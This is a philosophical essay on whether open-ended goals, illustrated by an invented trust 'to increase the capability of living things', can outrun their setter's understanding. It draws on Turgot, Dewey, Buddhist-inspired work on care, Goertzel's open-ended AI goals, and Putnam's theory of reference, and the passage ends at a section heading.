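# Whether a goal of expanding capability and life can reach beyond its setter's understanding

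## The question and four ways a setter's understanding can limit a goal

Most goals can be completed, as when a house is built or a patient recovers. An open-ended goal, such as more knowledge or more life, gives a direction of improvement but no state that would complete it. Several thinkers have proposed goals of this kind, partly because such a goal seems not to depend on how much its setter knew, and so seems unable to go out of date as a plan for a particular hospital does. Whether this is true is a question for the philosophy of practical reason, with help from decision theory and from welfare economics, which compares states of affairs by how well off people are in them.

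Suppose a founder endows a permanent trust "to increase the capability of living things and the extent of life". The trustees may spend the income however they think best for that purpose, and they appoint their own successors. The founder knows about as much biology as an attentive newspaper reader. She has only a hazy idea of which animals have minds, and she knows nothing about the year 2400. She admits this, and it is why she worded the purpose so broadly. What has she committed her trustees to?

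### An old complaint about founders

People have argued for centuries about real founders in much the same position. Diderot's *Encyclopedic Liberty*, a volume of political articles from the *Encyclopédie*, includes a 1757 article on permanent foundations by Turgot, later Louis XVI's finance minister. Turgot wrote that a founder wants the effect of his will to last for ever, but that even if his motives are pure, there are many reasons to doubt his enlightenment. The founder would have to distinguish society's real ills from its apparent ones, and remedies from palliatives, and foresee how a long series of unseen causes would affect his gift. Turgot's best example is leper hospitals, which he reported still covered Europe although leprosy had long been almost unknown there.

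Not all of his complaints are about knowledge. He also thought that founders cannot pass on their zeal to the people who will run the place a century later, so even a founder who knew everything about medicine could end up with nurses who lacked it. He shared the aim of almsgiving in Spain and parts of Italy but objected to the means. He believed that free food and shelter had spread poverty there by rewarding idleness, though he gave no figures. The leper hospitals failed differently. Their founders had built their picture of the world into the purpose itself, and when the world changed, the hospitals had almost nothing left to do.

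Mill made a similar point about ideas in *The Principles of Political Economy*. The founder of a school may want to dictate for ever what doctrines it teaches, but nobody can know what will be fit to teach centuries after their own death. Mill thought the law should enforce such terms only if a suitable authority could keep revising them after a certain interval. English judges of the period were less flexible. According to History Today's *Good for Nothing*, Sir John Romilly, Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges, declared in 1859 that the Chancery Court would not modernise even a charitable trust of the "most useless description".

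The difficulty still arises with charitable trusts. Johnson's *Limiting Dead Hand Control of Charitable Trusts* notes that these trusts are exempt from the Rule Against Perpetuities, which otherwise restricts how far into the future an owner can tie up property, even though the settlor (the person who creates a trust) has limited knowledge of how society will change. Johnson's classic example is the trust that Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop created by her will, which was more than 114 years old when Johnson wrote. The usual legal remedy is *cy pres*, a doctrine that lets a court alter the terms of a charitable gift when changed circumstances have made them hard to fulfil. Traditionally the court tries to work out what the donor would have wanted if she had foreseen the change.

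The founder of the invented trust can say she has learnt from all this, since she named no disease or doctrine and left her trustees free to change every detail. This fairly answers Mill, who objected to founders prescribing the details. It answers Turgot's doubt about the founder's enlightenment less clearly, because a broad purpose also depends on what its founder understands. Her broad purpose may reflect less of her ignorance than a narrow one would, or it may reflect just as much in a way that is harder to notice.

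### The terms

The founder is the *setter*, the person or group that adopts a goal or gives it to others. A *pursuer* is whoever acts on the goal. Her trustees are pursuers, and so was she before the deed, when she gave the money away herself.

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) illustrates a *final end* with a morning run. Someone who runs two miles just to be out there running has the run as a final end, and someone who runs to be healthy has it as a means, though the same run can be both. Likewise, a trustee who restores a marsh because she thinks the life in it is worth having for its own sake treats the founder's purpose as a final end, while one who restores it to keep his seat on the board does not. The purpose is also an *open-ended goal*, because no amount of life counts as enough under this deed. A trust to build one nature reserve, by contrast, could close once the reserve opened.

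*Capability* means what an agent is able to do or bring about, whether or not it does so. If the trustees build a fish ladder at a weir, a salmon that could now climb it has gained capability, even if it stays downstream all its life. The word has a more exact meaning in the capability approach, a framework for judging well-being that the economist Amartya Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes capabilities as the "doings and beings" that people can achieve if they choose, and functionings as the ones they have achieved. A capability requires a real opportunity, so a citizen who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport lacks the capability to vote.

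*Bounded rationality* is reasoning with limited information, time and computing power. The founder had one winter to settle her wording and had read two books on ecology. Even if she had read two hundred, she could not have traced the consequences of every possible clause. The term comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, whose *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed replacing the "global rationality" of economic man with a kind that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* contrasts bounded rationality with the reasoning of an imaginary agent who has complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to work out which is best.

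Lacking information is different from lacking the computing power to work out what one's information implies. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from what he already knows. The standard theory of rational belief requires him to compute it, even if the computation costs more than he could win. The founder lacks facts about the future, and she also hasn't worked out everything that follows from the words she chose.

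### Four limits

A setter in this condition might pass the limits of her understanding on to her goal in at least four ways. This division is original to this report and is not established in the literature. It helps keep an answer to one question from being mistaken for an answer to another.

The limit of *content* concerns what the words of the goal refer to. It is unclear, for example, whether viruses are living things, or whether an oak has capabilities, since welfare economics defines capabilities as what people can do if they choose and an oak doesn't choose. Writers on the capability approach also disagree about whether the ability to do harm is a capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a value-neutral definition includes the abilities to kill and to pollute, and that somebody who studies domestic violence needs a concept that covers a husband's power to commit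 it. On a value-laden definition, only abilities worth having count. Suppose a strain of tapeworm becomes able to infect a new host. Under the neutral definition, the trustees have to record this as a gain. Under the value-laden one, they must first know which abilities are worth having, and the founder left no list. Since she never thought about tapeworms, either something other than her thoughts determines whether the new ability is a gain, or nothing does.

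Even trustees who agree on what the words mean may not know what counts as more. This is the limit of *comparison*. Suppose one applicant wants to restore a peat bog that has few living things but is home to a few species that live nowhere else. Another wants to fertilise a patch of ocean and add a thousand tonnes of one common plankton. Both projects would extend life in some sense, and the founder had no ranking of them in mind. Her clause also asks for both capability and life, but a project can increase capability while reducing the extent of life, as a university built on a water meadow might.

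The limit of *choice* comes from the setter's reasons for adopting the goal. A persuasive dinner guest may have talked the founder into it, or she may have wanted a purpose that could never embarrass her. Schmidtz separates the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it. In his example, Kate is a teenager who wants to settle on a career, picks surgery, and comes to pursue it for its own sake. Trustees may likewise pursue the founder's purpose for its own sake when she chose it for other reasons, so their later devotion is no evidence of whether her reasons were good or bad.

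Philosophers dispute whether it is possible to choose a final end well. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1954 that reason has nothing to do with the choice of ends, and Schmidtz opens his essay with the remark in order to argue against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* lists among the subject's large issues whether the norms of practical reasoning can help us criticise our ends or apply only to the choice of means. If Russell was right, the founder's ignorance cannot have made her choice of a final end unreasonable, because no standard of reason applied to that choice.

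The last limit is *recognition*: whether the setter could tell that the goal was being met. Suppose the trust's money helps a lineage of octopus develop abilities that humans have no name for. The founder could watch one of these octopuses for a week without noticing those abilities. A setter who cannot recognise the thing itself will be tempted to rely on a sign of it, which can mislead. Turgot described houses for repentant women that demanded proof of a debauched life at the door. The rule was meant to keep the money from going to other purposes, and it probably did. But the proof showed debauchery, which can be documented, rather than the repentance the houses were for. Turgot also thought such houses were powerless against the causes of the evil.

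### How the limits come apart

A woman wants the cure for her sister's rare disease but doesn't know what it is. It might be a drug or a change of diet. She would still recognise success, because her sister would get well and stay well, and her reasons for choosing the goal are sound. Her ignorance therefore doesn't limit recognition or choice. Whether it limits the content of her goal depends on how a phrase like "the cure" refers to something the speaker cannot identify.

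The founder could have made the opposite mistake. Suppose she had written "to increase the dry weight, in tonnes, of all living matter on the estate". The words are fairly clear, and a surveyor could send her a figure every spring to compare with the last. She might still have had no good reason to choose this goal, and have picked it only because she knew a surveyor. The trustees could achieve it very well by planting the whole estate with bamboo.

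Recognition can fail even when the setter understands the goal in the other three ways. Somebody who pays to seal a mine shaft so that nobody falls into it in the next thousand years knows what she wants and why, and knows that fewer falls are better than more, but she will not be alive to find out how many people fall. Comparison can also fail alone. Parents may know what a good education is, have excellent reasons to want one for their daughter, and recognise it when she has it, without being able to say whether a year of music or a year of Greek would give her more of it.

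The four limits partly depend on one another. If a goal's words refer to nothing, there is nothing to compare or recognise. A setter who cannot rank two improvements will also have trouble recognising small ones, though she may still notice a large one. But a proof that the founder's clause has a definite content would not show that she had grounds for choosing it, and the word "capability" could still have a meaning even if nobody can measure capability.

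### A trivial reading and a substantive one

The claim that no goal can reach beyond its setter's understanding may mean only that every goal comes from someone with finite knowledge. That is true of the trust, the leper hospital and a plan to boil an egg, but it implies nothing about what any of them requires. Whoever first worked out how to add one to a number did not have to think of every number the rule could produce.

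On the substantive reading, the setter's finite knowledge fixes or distorts what the goal demands. It would fix the demand if the trustees owed the founder only what she had in mind. If she was thinking of forests and fish, a form of life with a chemistry unknown to her would fall outside the deed, even if the trustees admired it. Her knowledge would distort the demand if her mistakes led the trustees to results she would not have wanted. For example, she might have assumed that more capable creatures fare better, and her trustees, faithfully following the clause, might breed cleverer rats that suffer more.

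The substantive reading can be true of one limit and false of another, so there is reason to expect more than one answer to the question about the trust. The leper hospitals are a fairly clear case for that reading, and the cure is a fairly clear case against it, at least as far as recognition goes. The founder's clause has something in common with each. She described something she could not specify if asked, as the woman with the sick sister did, and she had to describe it in the categories of her own time, such as "living things" and "capability", as the men who built the hospitals did.

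## Growth, care and self-transcendence as goals without an end state

The founder of the invented trust still had to describe what she wanted, however broad her clause. Some thinkers have tried to set goals with less description. John Dewey held that the goal of growing is more growing. A group of Buddhist scholars, biologists and computer scientists recommends a vow to give other beings whatever makes them flourish. Some theorists of artificial intelligence want a system to become something it cannot yet understand. Under these proposals, the setter doesn't have to say what success would look like. The process of growing, the beings served, or a later self determines that instead.

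### Dewey on growth

In a chapter on growth in children in *Democracy and Education* (1916), the American philosopher John Dewey argued against teachers who treat a child as an unfinished adult and think education ends once the child has gained what it lacks. He thought immaturity was a power, the ability to develop. A chick pecks accurately within hours of hatching, while a human infant needs about six months to judge whether it can reach an object it sees. But the chick's early skill limits it. The infant has to try many combinations of movements, so it picks up methods that are useful elsewhere and learns how to learn.

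Dewey's argument against an end state begins with the premise that to live is to develop. If teachers make a fixed state the goal of development, they are aiming at a state in which development has stopped, which he called an "Ungrowth". Yet an adult who finds that he can't grow any further mourns it as a loss. Dewey concluded that growth is itself an end and has no end beyond it, and that there is nothing "to which growth is relative save more growth". Four years later he extended the idea from education to morals and held that growth itself is the only moral end.

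The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. They rule out a goal that consists in having finished, but growth might still serve something else that has no end. A cellist may keep improving until she is eighty and dread the day she stops, but she still improves for the sake of the music. If someone offered her endless improvement at chess instead, she could sensibly refuse.

In *A More Practical Pedagogical Ideal*, Ralston draws on a book by the philosopher Naoko Saito and names four critics who challenged Dewey's followers to identify a proper end for growth: Boyd Bode, Randolph Bourne, Allan Bloom and John Patrick Diggins. They feared that without one, the principle of growth would lead children into moral relativism and chaos. Saito thinks it need not. She reads Dewey in the light of Emerson, who held that a person can keep trying to surpass her present self without picturing a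 perfected one. The philosopher Richard Rorty went further and refused to name an end, because he thought a criterion of growth would cut the future down to the size of the present.

Rorty's remark clearly expresses the hope that an open-ended goal can reach beyond its setter's understanding. Ralston objects that teachers inspired by Dewey still have to know how to help the children in front of them grow. The founder's trustees would have the same problem if their purpose were "growth" and nobody could say what counted as growth, because they could not tell a good application from a bad one. A criterion also need not limit the future, so long as the people who use it can revise it, as Mill wanted for the terms of a school's endowment.

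### The burglar

More than twenty years later, in *Experience & Education*, Dewey took up a sharper form of the objection, that a man who starts out as a burglar may grow, with practice, into a highly expert one. Dewey agreed that he may, but asked whether growth in this direction promotes or hinders "growth in general". He left his readers to decide whether it creates the conditions for further growth or shuts the man off from chances to grow in new directions.

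Dewey presumably expected the answer to be that burglary cuts off further growth, and it often must, because of the secrecy and the prison terms. But a burglar might also study metallurgy and alarm circuits, and learn two languages from the dealers who buy his silver. If nobody ever catches him, he may well pass the test. If somebody does, he fails because of good police work, and the test still ignores the people he robbed. Dewey could have included them, since he thought all human experience was ultimately social and defended democracy on the ground that it gives a better quality of experience to more people. On a wider test, the burglar's skill would count against him because it sets back his victims' growth. That test is better, but it requires weighing one person's growth against another's.

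A bare version of the test is circular. If we number the experiences of an endless life 1, 2, 3 and so on, then under this version experience *n* is educative exactly when experience *n* + 1 is. We could call all of the experiences educative or none of them without breaking this rule, because it makes each verdict depend on the next one and never supplies a verdict to start from.

Dewey called an experience miseducative if it arrests or distorts the growth of further experience. Such an experience may make a person callous, give him an automatic skill but leave him in a rut, or be so disconnected from his other experiences that he becomes scatter-brained. A spoilt child, for example, learns to expect people to cater to him and copes badly when something takes effort. A teacher can observe these effects without a prior theory of growth, so the test is not merely circular. But the test reflects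 the value Dewey placed on curiosity, initiative and sensitivity, so growth does have a direction, towards the sort of person who has these qualities.

Alan Ryan, a biographer of Dewey whom Ralston quotes, thought that Dewey found his criterion of growth-promoting experience in democracy. This makes for a longer circular argument. In *Experience & Education*, Dewey prefers democracy for the quality of experience it makes possible, and he tells good experience from bad by the further experience it leads to. Someone who already accepts one of these ideas may find that the others support it, but the argument gives a critic who doubts all of them no independent reason to accept any.

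Applying the test of "growth in general" also requires weighing the avenues a pursuit opens against those it closes. Dewey noticed that a person who becomes a lawyer or a physician grows more responsive to some things and relatively immune to others. Someone who spends ten years learning surgery also gives up whatever else they could have learned in that time. Almost any serious pursuit involves such trade-offs, and Dewey gave no method for weighing them.

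Dewey's own rankings show how much a judge's assumptions can affect a judgement of growth without the judge noticing. To illustrate the difference between putting up with an environment and controlling it, *Democracy and Education* compares a "savage" tribe that manages to live on a desert plain with a "civilized" people who arrive, irrigate it, and search the world for plants that will flourish there. Dewey thought the second people obviously showed more growth. A reader today may think of emptied rivers and salted soil, or of how much a people has to learn before it can live in a desert without irrigation. Although Dewey's principle named no end state, he ranked the two peoples much as one would expect of an American progressive in 1916. The founders of the leper hospitals were wrong about the purpose itself, whereas Dewey's picture of the world affected his judgement of which cases served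 the purpose.

Dewey relied on the educator to judge where a child's experience is heading, because the educator's greater maturity lets him see it. This is reasonable for a young child. It helps much less when an adult is trying something nobody has done before, and humanity as a whole has no more mature educator to judge for it.

### A vow to give others what they need

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) describe growth whose direction comes from outside the agent that grows. They start from a general account of minds. *Stress* is the gap between a system's present condition and its best one, *care* is concern to relieve stress, and *intelligence* is the ability to identify stress and work towards relieving it. An agent's *cognitive light cone* is the boundary, in space and time, of the largest goals it can pursue. The term comes from relativity, where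 a light cone contains the events that a signal from a given point could reach. A bacterium manages the sugar concentration around it, with a little memory and foresight. A dog has a larger cone, but it probably can't care about something happening 100 miles away in two months. People have goals that extend past their own deaths.

The authors then distinguish two light cones. The physical light cone contains the states an agent could reach from where it is, and the care light cone contains the states it cares about. A woman in Leeds can care about a drought she can't relieve, and she could do thousands of things this afternoon that don't interest her.

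Light cones can grow. Doctor and colleagues describe cells joined by gap junctions, channels that carry signals directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. On their account, a single cell's goal is to become two cells, while the joined cells have the goal of making an organ, for example with the right number of fingers, which no single cell could represent. The collective holds this goal and can represent it, and no lone cell ever adopted it, so the goal is not beyond its setter's understanding.

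A human being can instead adopt the "goal of increasing one's goals". The authors model this goal on the Bodhisattva vow of Mahāyāna Buddhism. Whoever takes the vow promises to achieve awakening, which includes knowledge of all things, in order to help every sentient being in all of space and time.

Doctor and colleagues base their central argument on the claim that what people want for themselves depends on who and what they think they are. Human beings have fairly similar ideas about this, so they want similar things, such as pleasure, wealth and health. Even a man who wants the whole universe wants it for a short and predictable list of purposes. But a person who vows to give others whatever makes them flourish takes the content of her goal from them, and they are infinite in number, with infinitely diverse needs. Doctor and colleagues conclude that no single mind's idea of itself limits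 what the vow requires, and that the work has no end state.

This improves on the founder's clause. If she had written "whatever makes living things flourish", the octopuses' unnamed abilities would have had more bearing on what her trustees owed them, provided that such a phrase can refer to needs its author never thought of.

The authors' claim that there is no end state depends heavily on there being infinitely many beings, or on their needs always changing. If a finite number of beings all eventually awakened, the vow would be complete. The definition of stress also implies a best condition for each being, in which no gap remains. The authors add that a wider cone and greater intelligence bring more problems, so becoming more intelligent never brings lasting peace. That may well be true of human history so far, but they do not prove it of every possible mind.

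### Three other sweeping vows

A limitless scope can't be all that matters, because some much less attractive vows have it too. Doctor and colleagues compare the Bodhisattva with somebody who vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for his own pleasure. They say this ambition has the same reach but amounts only to a single mind's satisfaction, so both the path and the end state are easy to imagine. The end state certainly is, but the path seems much harder to imagine than they allow. A tyrant with infinitely many different subjects would have to find out how each might resist, and would need nearly as much knowledge of them as the Bodhisattva does.

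A second comparison is with someone who pledges to know everything there is to know. The light cone marks what an agent can measure and try to modify, but a wish for knowledge alone gives no explicit reason to modify anything. The paper therefore tentatively suggests that this quest would become passive. The caution is wise, because inquirers do change the world when they dig up cities and build telescopes. Still, they change it only as far as the inquiry requires, and could study a famine without trying to relieve it.

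Māra is the most difficult case. In Buddhist scripture he is sometimes a demon who tries to distract the Buddha on the eve of his awakening and sometimes a general principle of deception. He wants nothing for himself. He pledges to prevent the awakening of all beings, wherever they are, so his concern is as universal and as fully directed at others as the Bodhisattva's. Doctor and colleagues reply that his drive seems to reduce to keeping things as they are, which takes far less measurement and modification than endless transformation.

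That reply fits badly with their own account of biology, in which living things work constantly to hold a set point while the world pushes them away from it, and intelligence comes from this work. Keeping infinitely many beings unawakened while Bodhisattvas everywhere tried to wake them would take a great deal of the same kind of work. The size of a light cone therefore doesn't separate benevolence from malice. The Bodhisattva vow is better than Māra's because it is good for the beings concerned, and a person must already care about their good to prefer it.

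### Concern without knowledge

Doctor and colleagues write that "simply committing" to the Bodhisattva vow takes a person's sphere of measurement and activity from finite to infinite, though they grant that somebody who has just taken it is unlikely to notice any difference. Their framework contains two measures of intelligence, the size of a person's goals and her capacity to identify and relieve stress. The vow makes a new Bodhisattva limitlessly intelligent by the first measure, but she is no better at identifying or relieving stress than she was before, and still can't tell, for example, whether a limpet is unwell.

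The vow includes a promise to seek knowledge of all things, so it does give her a reason to find out, unlike someone who never cared about limpets. Until she finds out, though, she will act on the idea of flourishing she already has, and she may do harm despite caring, like the almsgivers Turgot criticised. If she has only ever looked after dogs, for example, she may give a solitary octopus a companion, and one of them may eat the other.

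Some needs also conflict, however well she understands them. A heron flourishes by eating frogs. Someone who promises to give both heron and frog whatever makes them flourish must either rank one above the other or change the heron so that it can flourish without eating frogs.

### Whether caring about everything leaves any goal

The theory has a further internal difficulty. Doctor and colleagues write that goals cease to exist when the care cone shrinks to a point or extends over every possible state. Yet they draw the new Bodhisattva with a care cone that covers everything, so it is unclear whether she still has goals after taking the vow.

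Their drawing also includes a finite physical cone, which they call equally necessary. Without it, they say, the drawing would show pure perfection, beyond any context. A defender could take the finite cone as the answer, because it means the Bodhisattva can reach only a few of the states she cares about and so always has something left to do.

That explains why her work is unfinished, but it doesn't give her a goal. To have a goal she must prefer some states to others, and being able to reach fewer of them does not create a preference. If a traveller has three roads open to her and cares equally about arriving at the end of each, having only three gives her no reason to take one of them.

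The trouble seems to come from two senses of "care", both of which appear when Doctor and colleagues apply the theory to chess. At one point, they use a position containing a checkmate, which the player wants, as an example of what lies inside her care cone. A little later, the cone contains the positions she takes into account, so a perfect player who could see every possibility would have a cone covering all possible boards. That player still wants to win. If caring about a state means wanting it, then caring equally about every state does abolish goals, and no physical cone will restore them. If it means taking the state into account, the Bodhisattva keeps her goals, and they were wrong to say that goals cease. The vow makes sense only with the second meaning. She takes every being's condition into account and prefers the conditions in which they flourish, so what she ought to do still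 depends on what flourishing is.

### Intelligence that forms its own goals

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that a "universal goal" that included every goal at once would be absurd, because any actions that served some of those goals would harm others. A goal gives an agent a perspective on its environment, from which some states are better than others, and without a perspective the agent can't act intelligently.

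Weinbaum and Veitas criticized a definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition takes the goals as given. Weinbaum and Veitas thought general intelligence starts earlier, when problems and goals first take shape, and they called this process *open-ended intelligence*.

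To describe it they borrowed the idea of *individuation* from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Individuation is the process through which an individual comes to exist, with a boundary between it and everything else. Their example is an argument between two people. While it lasts, one of them may suddenly see the other's point, or the two may come to blows, and nobody could deduce which from rules laid down beforehand. Whatever they agree on becomes a structure that constrains what they do next, and what they do next may alter the structure. Weinbaum and Veitas write such a process as a chain,

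S₁ → O₁ → S₂ → O₂ → S₃ → …

in which each S is a structure and each O is an operation that turns one structure into another. They compare it to a computer program that rewrites its own code as it runs.

Their case for open-endedness rests on two premises, that an agent needs a perspective before it can have goals and that perspectives form through interactions whose results nobody can predict. They conclude that a theory starting from given goals leaves out the process that produces them, and that this process doesn't stop at any given goal. Their main example is natural evolution, which they think deserves to be called general intelligence more than anything else does.

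This may be a good account of where goals come from, but it gives no basis for choosing among them. Weinbaum and Veitas list rivers, galaxies and wars among the things that undergo individuation, and they say that disintegration, as well as integration, plays a significant part in the process. If the founder had told her trustees to promote individuation, they could have followed her instruction by spending the money on either a marsh or a war.

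### Goertzel's two goals

In *Open-Ended Motivations*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel tries to derive two goals, G0 and G1, from this theory. A system that pursues G0 maintains its individuation and also transcends itself, growing into something broader and incomprehensible that encompasses what it is now. A system that pursues G1 enables G0 for all systems. Goertzel contrasts both goals with the usual design for a learning machine, in which engineers specify a reward and the machine maximises the reward it expects. In his view, a machine that covered the universe with paperclips would fail at both parts of G0, because it would destroy its own individuality and would not grow into anything broader.

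The two halves conflict. Stability can rule out some kinds of growth, and a thing that changes radically loses any guarantee that it will continue to exist. Since a complex system has to foster both, Goertzel concludes that its core goal is "paradoxical, self-contradictory". He recommends handling it with a paraconsistent logic, which allows someone to accept a contradiction without having to accept every other statement. For anyone who is really growing, he says, "future me is the same as past me" is both true and false.

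G0 does not require a system to keep all its properties while also changing some of them, which would be a contradiction. Weinbaum and Veitas describe a "fluid identity", a series of organised wholes C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, in which neighbours share most of their parts while distant members may be radically different. For example, a board of ten trustees that replaces one original member each year can keep nine of its ten members from one year to the next and still have none of its original members after ten years.

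Goertzel wants a successor that encompasses the original. The board doesn't meet this condition, since its first ten trustees have all gone, but a library could. If the librarians never discard a book and keep buying more, the original collection may end up as a hundredth of the library's holdings. The library would then be vastly different but still contain every old book. One consistent case is enough to show that the two halves of G0 do not contradict each other in general.

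Goertzel's own formal sketch supports this. It has two implications: a strong individual leads to radical transformation, and radical transformation leads to an individual that is not strong. He gives the second an uncertain truth value, "let's say .5". From these he derives a series over time in which the system is strongly individuated, then weakly, then strongly again, with a burst of transformation between quieter periods. The series contains no contradiction, because the system is never both strong and not strong at the same time. The two implications alone don't explain why a weakened individual would recover. For that, Goertzel can draw on what the philosopher Charles Peirce called the tendency to take habits, through which new patterns settle and repeat.

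The conflict is a difficult trade-off because a system with limited resources has to divide them between staying itself and becoming something else, and G0 includes no rule for doing so. Goertzel accepts that a radical transformation may mean sacrificing continuity. He also describes minds that forget how they changed, and so can't trace a path from their old selves to their new ones. It isn't clear how large a break in continuity would count as failing at the first half of the goal.

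The word "incomprehensible" is a bigger problem, because someone who can't understand a future self can't judge whether it is "broader" than her present one. Suppose a mathematician could open a notebook she will write in twenty years, and couldn't follow a line of it. It might contain a great discovery, or she might have lost her mind by then. Only the discovery would come from a self that was broader and encompassed her present one, but she couldn't tell which she was reading. Goertzel concedes something close to this. An observer can often identify in retrospect the goals that an open-ended system was pursuing, but it is generally impossible or infeasible to identify in advance the goals it will appear to pursue after it has transcended itself.

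With G1, the trade-off is between systems as well as within them. A tapeworm, for example, harms its host by maintaining itself and growing. Goertzel suggests that in a cooperative group each member aims to stay on the Pareto frontier for all the members and the group as a whole, which is the set of arrangements in which none of them can do better unless another does worse. This rules out waste but usually leaves very many arrangements, including some in which one member has nearly everything, so anyone pursuing G1 would still have to choose among them.

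### The limits each proposal claims to escape

Dewey mainly claims to escape the limit of content. If growth has no end beyond itself, teachers need no picture of the finished person and can't hand on a mistaken one. He also claims to escape the limit of choice, because if growth is subordinate to nothing, nobody has to justify it by anything further. He doesn't claim to escape the limit of recognition, and leaves recognition to experienced adults. His answer to the limit of comparison is "growth in general", but this works only for someone who can already add up different kinds of growth.

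Doctor and colleagues claim that the vow also escapes the limit of content, because others' needs decide what it requires. The vow-taker promises to overcome the limit of recognition through an endless education, but she starts out no better at seeing what others need than she was before the vow. Their reason for choosing the vow is that it advances intelligence, but Māra could give much the same reason for his. They offer no way to compare the heron's gain with the frog's loss.

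Weinbaum and Veitas take the most radical position on the limit of choice. If goals form in the course of a process, no setter has to choose them beforehand, so none can choose them badly. Goertzel's account still needs a setter, because somebody has to decide to adopt G0 and G1 or build them into a machine. He claims that a system can aim at a successor it does not comprehend, which would avoid the limit of content, and he largely accepts that the limit of recognition then applies. His claim, like Dewey's and the Buddhist one, depends on whether a setter can aim at something they cannot describe, such as a later self, a grown child or a stranger's need.

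## Whether a goal can be about something its setter does not understand

Aiming at something one cannot describe is a lot like searching for something one does not know. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno finds that he can no longer say what virtue is, and Socrates proposes that they look for it together. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something if he knows nothing at all about its nature. Which of the many things he doesn't know will he search for? And if he happens to find it, how will he know that it is the thing he didn't know?

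Socrates turns this into a dilemma:

1. A person either knows a thing or does not know it.
2. If he knows it, he has no need to inquire about it.
3. If he does not know it, he cannot inquire about it, because he does not know what to inquire about.
4. So inquiry is always either needless or impossible.

The dilemma leaves out Meno's last question, about how a searcher would recognize what he was looking for, but the rest applies easily to goals. If the founder of the trust knows what she is asking for, her goal stays within her understanding. If she doesn't know, she seems not to have asked her trustees for anything in particular.

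The usual replies reject the assumption that knowledge is all or nothing. The translator of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno* notes that Meno's challenge raises this issue. The second premise is true only of someone who already knows everything he might want to find out about a thing, and the third only of someone who knows nothing about it. Most inquirers know something about it but not everything. The woman who wants a cure for her sister can't name a drug or a diet, but she knows that the cure is whatever would make her sister well. The remaining question is how little a setter can know about a thing and still have a goal that is about it.

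### Twin Earth

In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can use many ordinary words to refer to something without having in mind a description that fits only that thing. Their argument casts doubt on the natural view that someone setting a goal needs such a description for the goal to be about a particular thing.

Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), made the case with a science-fiction example. Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like ours, where some people speak English. But the liquid in its lakes, which they call "water", is a different compound with a long formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and at normal temperatures nobody could tell the two apart. In 1750, when no one on either planet knows the chemistry, Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂, who has exactly the same thoughts and feelings,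 lives on Twin Earth.

The *extension* of a word is the set of things it is true of. Putnam held that the extension of "water" was H₂O when Oscar₁ used the word and XYZ when Oscar₂ did, just as it would be two centuries later. Since the two men do not differ psychologically, a speaker's state of mind alone can't determine what his words refer to.

Putnam explained this by looking at how people teach the word. Someone points to a glass and says that this liquid is called water. He assumes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what his neighbours call water, and if it turns out to contain gin, he withdraws the lesson. Otherwise, a thing is water exactly when it is the same liquid as what is in the glass. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of scientific work, and later work may overturn the answer. The teacher can still fix what the word refers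 to by pointing to a sample, without knowing what water is.

The account also covers changes in theory over time. Suppose Archimedes had owned a piece of metal that passed every test for gold known in his day but was not gold. Putnam thought Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold, though nobody alive then could have corrected him. Putnam held that we can say he was wrong, using the best theory available. This assumes that later theories are better descriptions of the same things, and Putnam accepted that anyone who rejects that assumption should give up talking about extensions.

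If "life" works like "water", the founder's ignorance of biology matters much less than it seemed. She could point to a salmon, some marsh grass and herself, and mean whatever is of the same kind as these. Whether the deed covered a creature with an unknown chemistry would then depend on what the creature was, not on what she had in mind when she signed.

### Borrowing meaning from other people

Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two trees were the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. For example, people who wear gold rings can talk about gold because a few other people can test whether a ring is gold.

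In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) extended the point from words to beliefs and fears. He imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and tells his doctor he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and sensations, in a community that uses "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments as well, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that in this community the man has no beliefs about arthritis, since nobody there has taught him a word that means arthritis. His attitudes differ between the two communities, although everything inside him is the same.

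A goal is also an attitude, so the argument should apply to goals. If the first man wants to be rid of his arthritis, a treatment that cures his joints gives him what he wants even if his thigh still hurts. In the second community, the same treatment would give the man only part of what he wants.

The philosopher Gareth Evans did not accept that reference can depend so heavily on others. *The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor* traces his disagreement with Putnam to a principle of discrimination, which Evans accepted and Putnam rejected. Under this principle, a person can think about a thing only if she can distinguish it from other things, so someone who couldn't tell elms from beeches could repeat the word "elm" without thinking about elms. This is close to Meno's second question. A defender of Putnam can answer that she does know one thing that distinguishes elms, which is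 that her neighbours call them "elms". That would be enough for a nursery to fill her order for elms, though it may not satisfy Evans.

Experts can extend the founder's goal only as far as their own understanding. Putnam didn't rely on the division of linguistic labour in the case of the two Oscars, because nobody in 1750 was an expert on the nature of water. Similarly, there is still no generally accepted account of the nature of life.

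### Defining life too early

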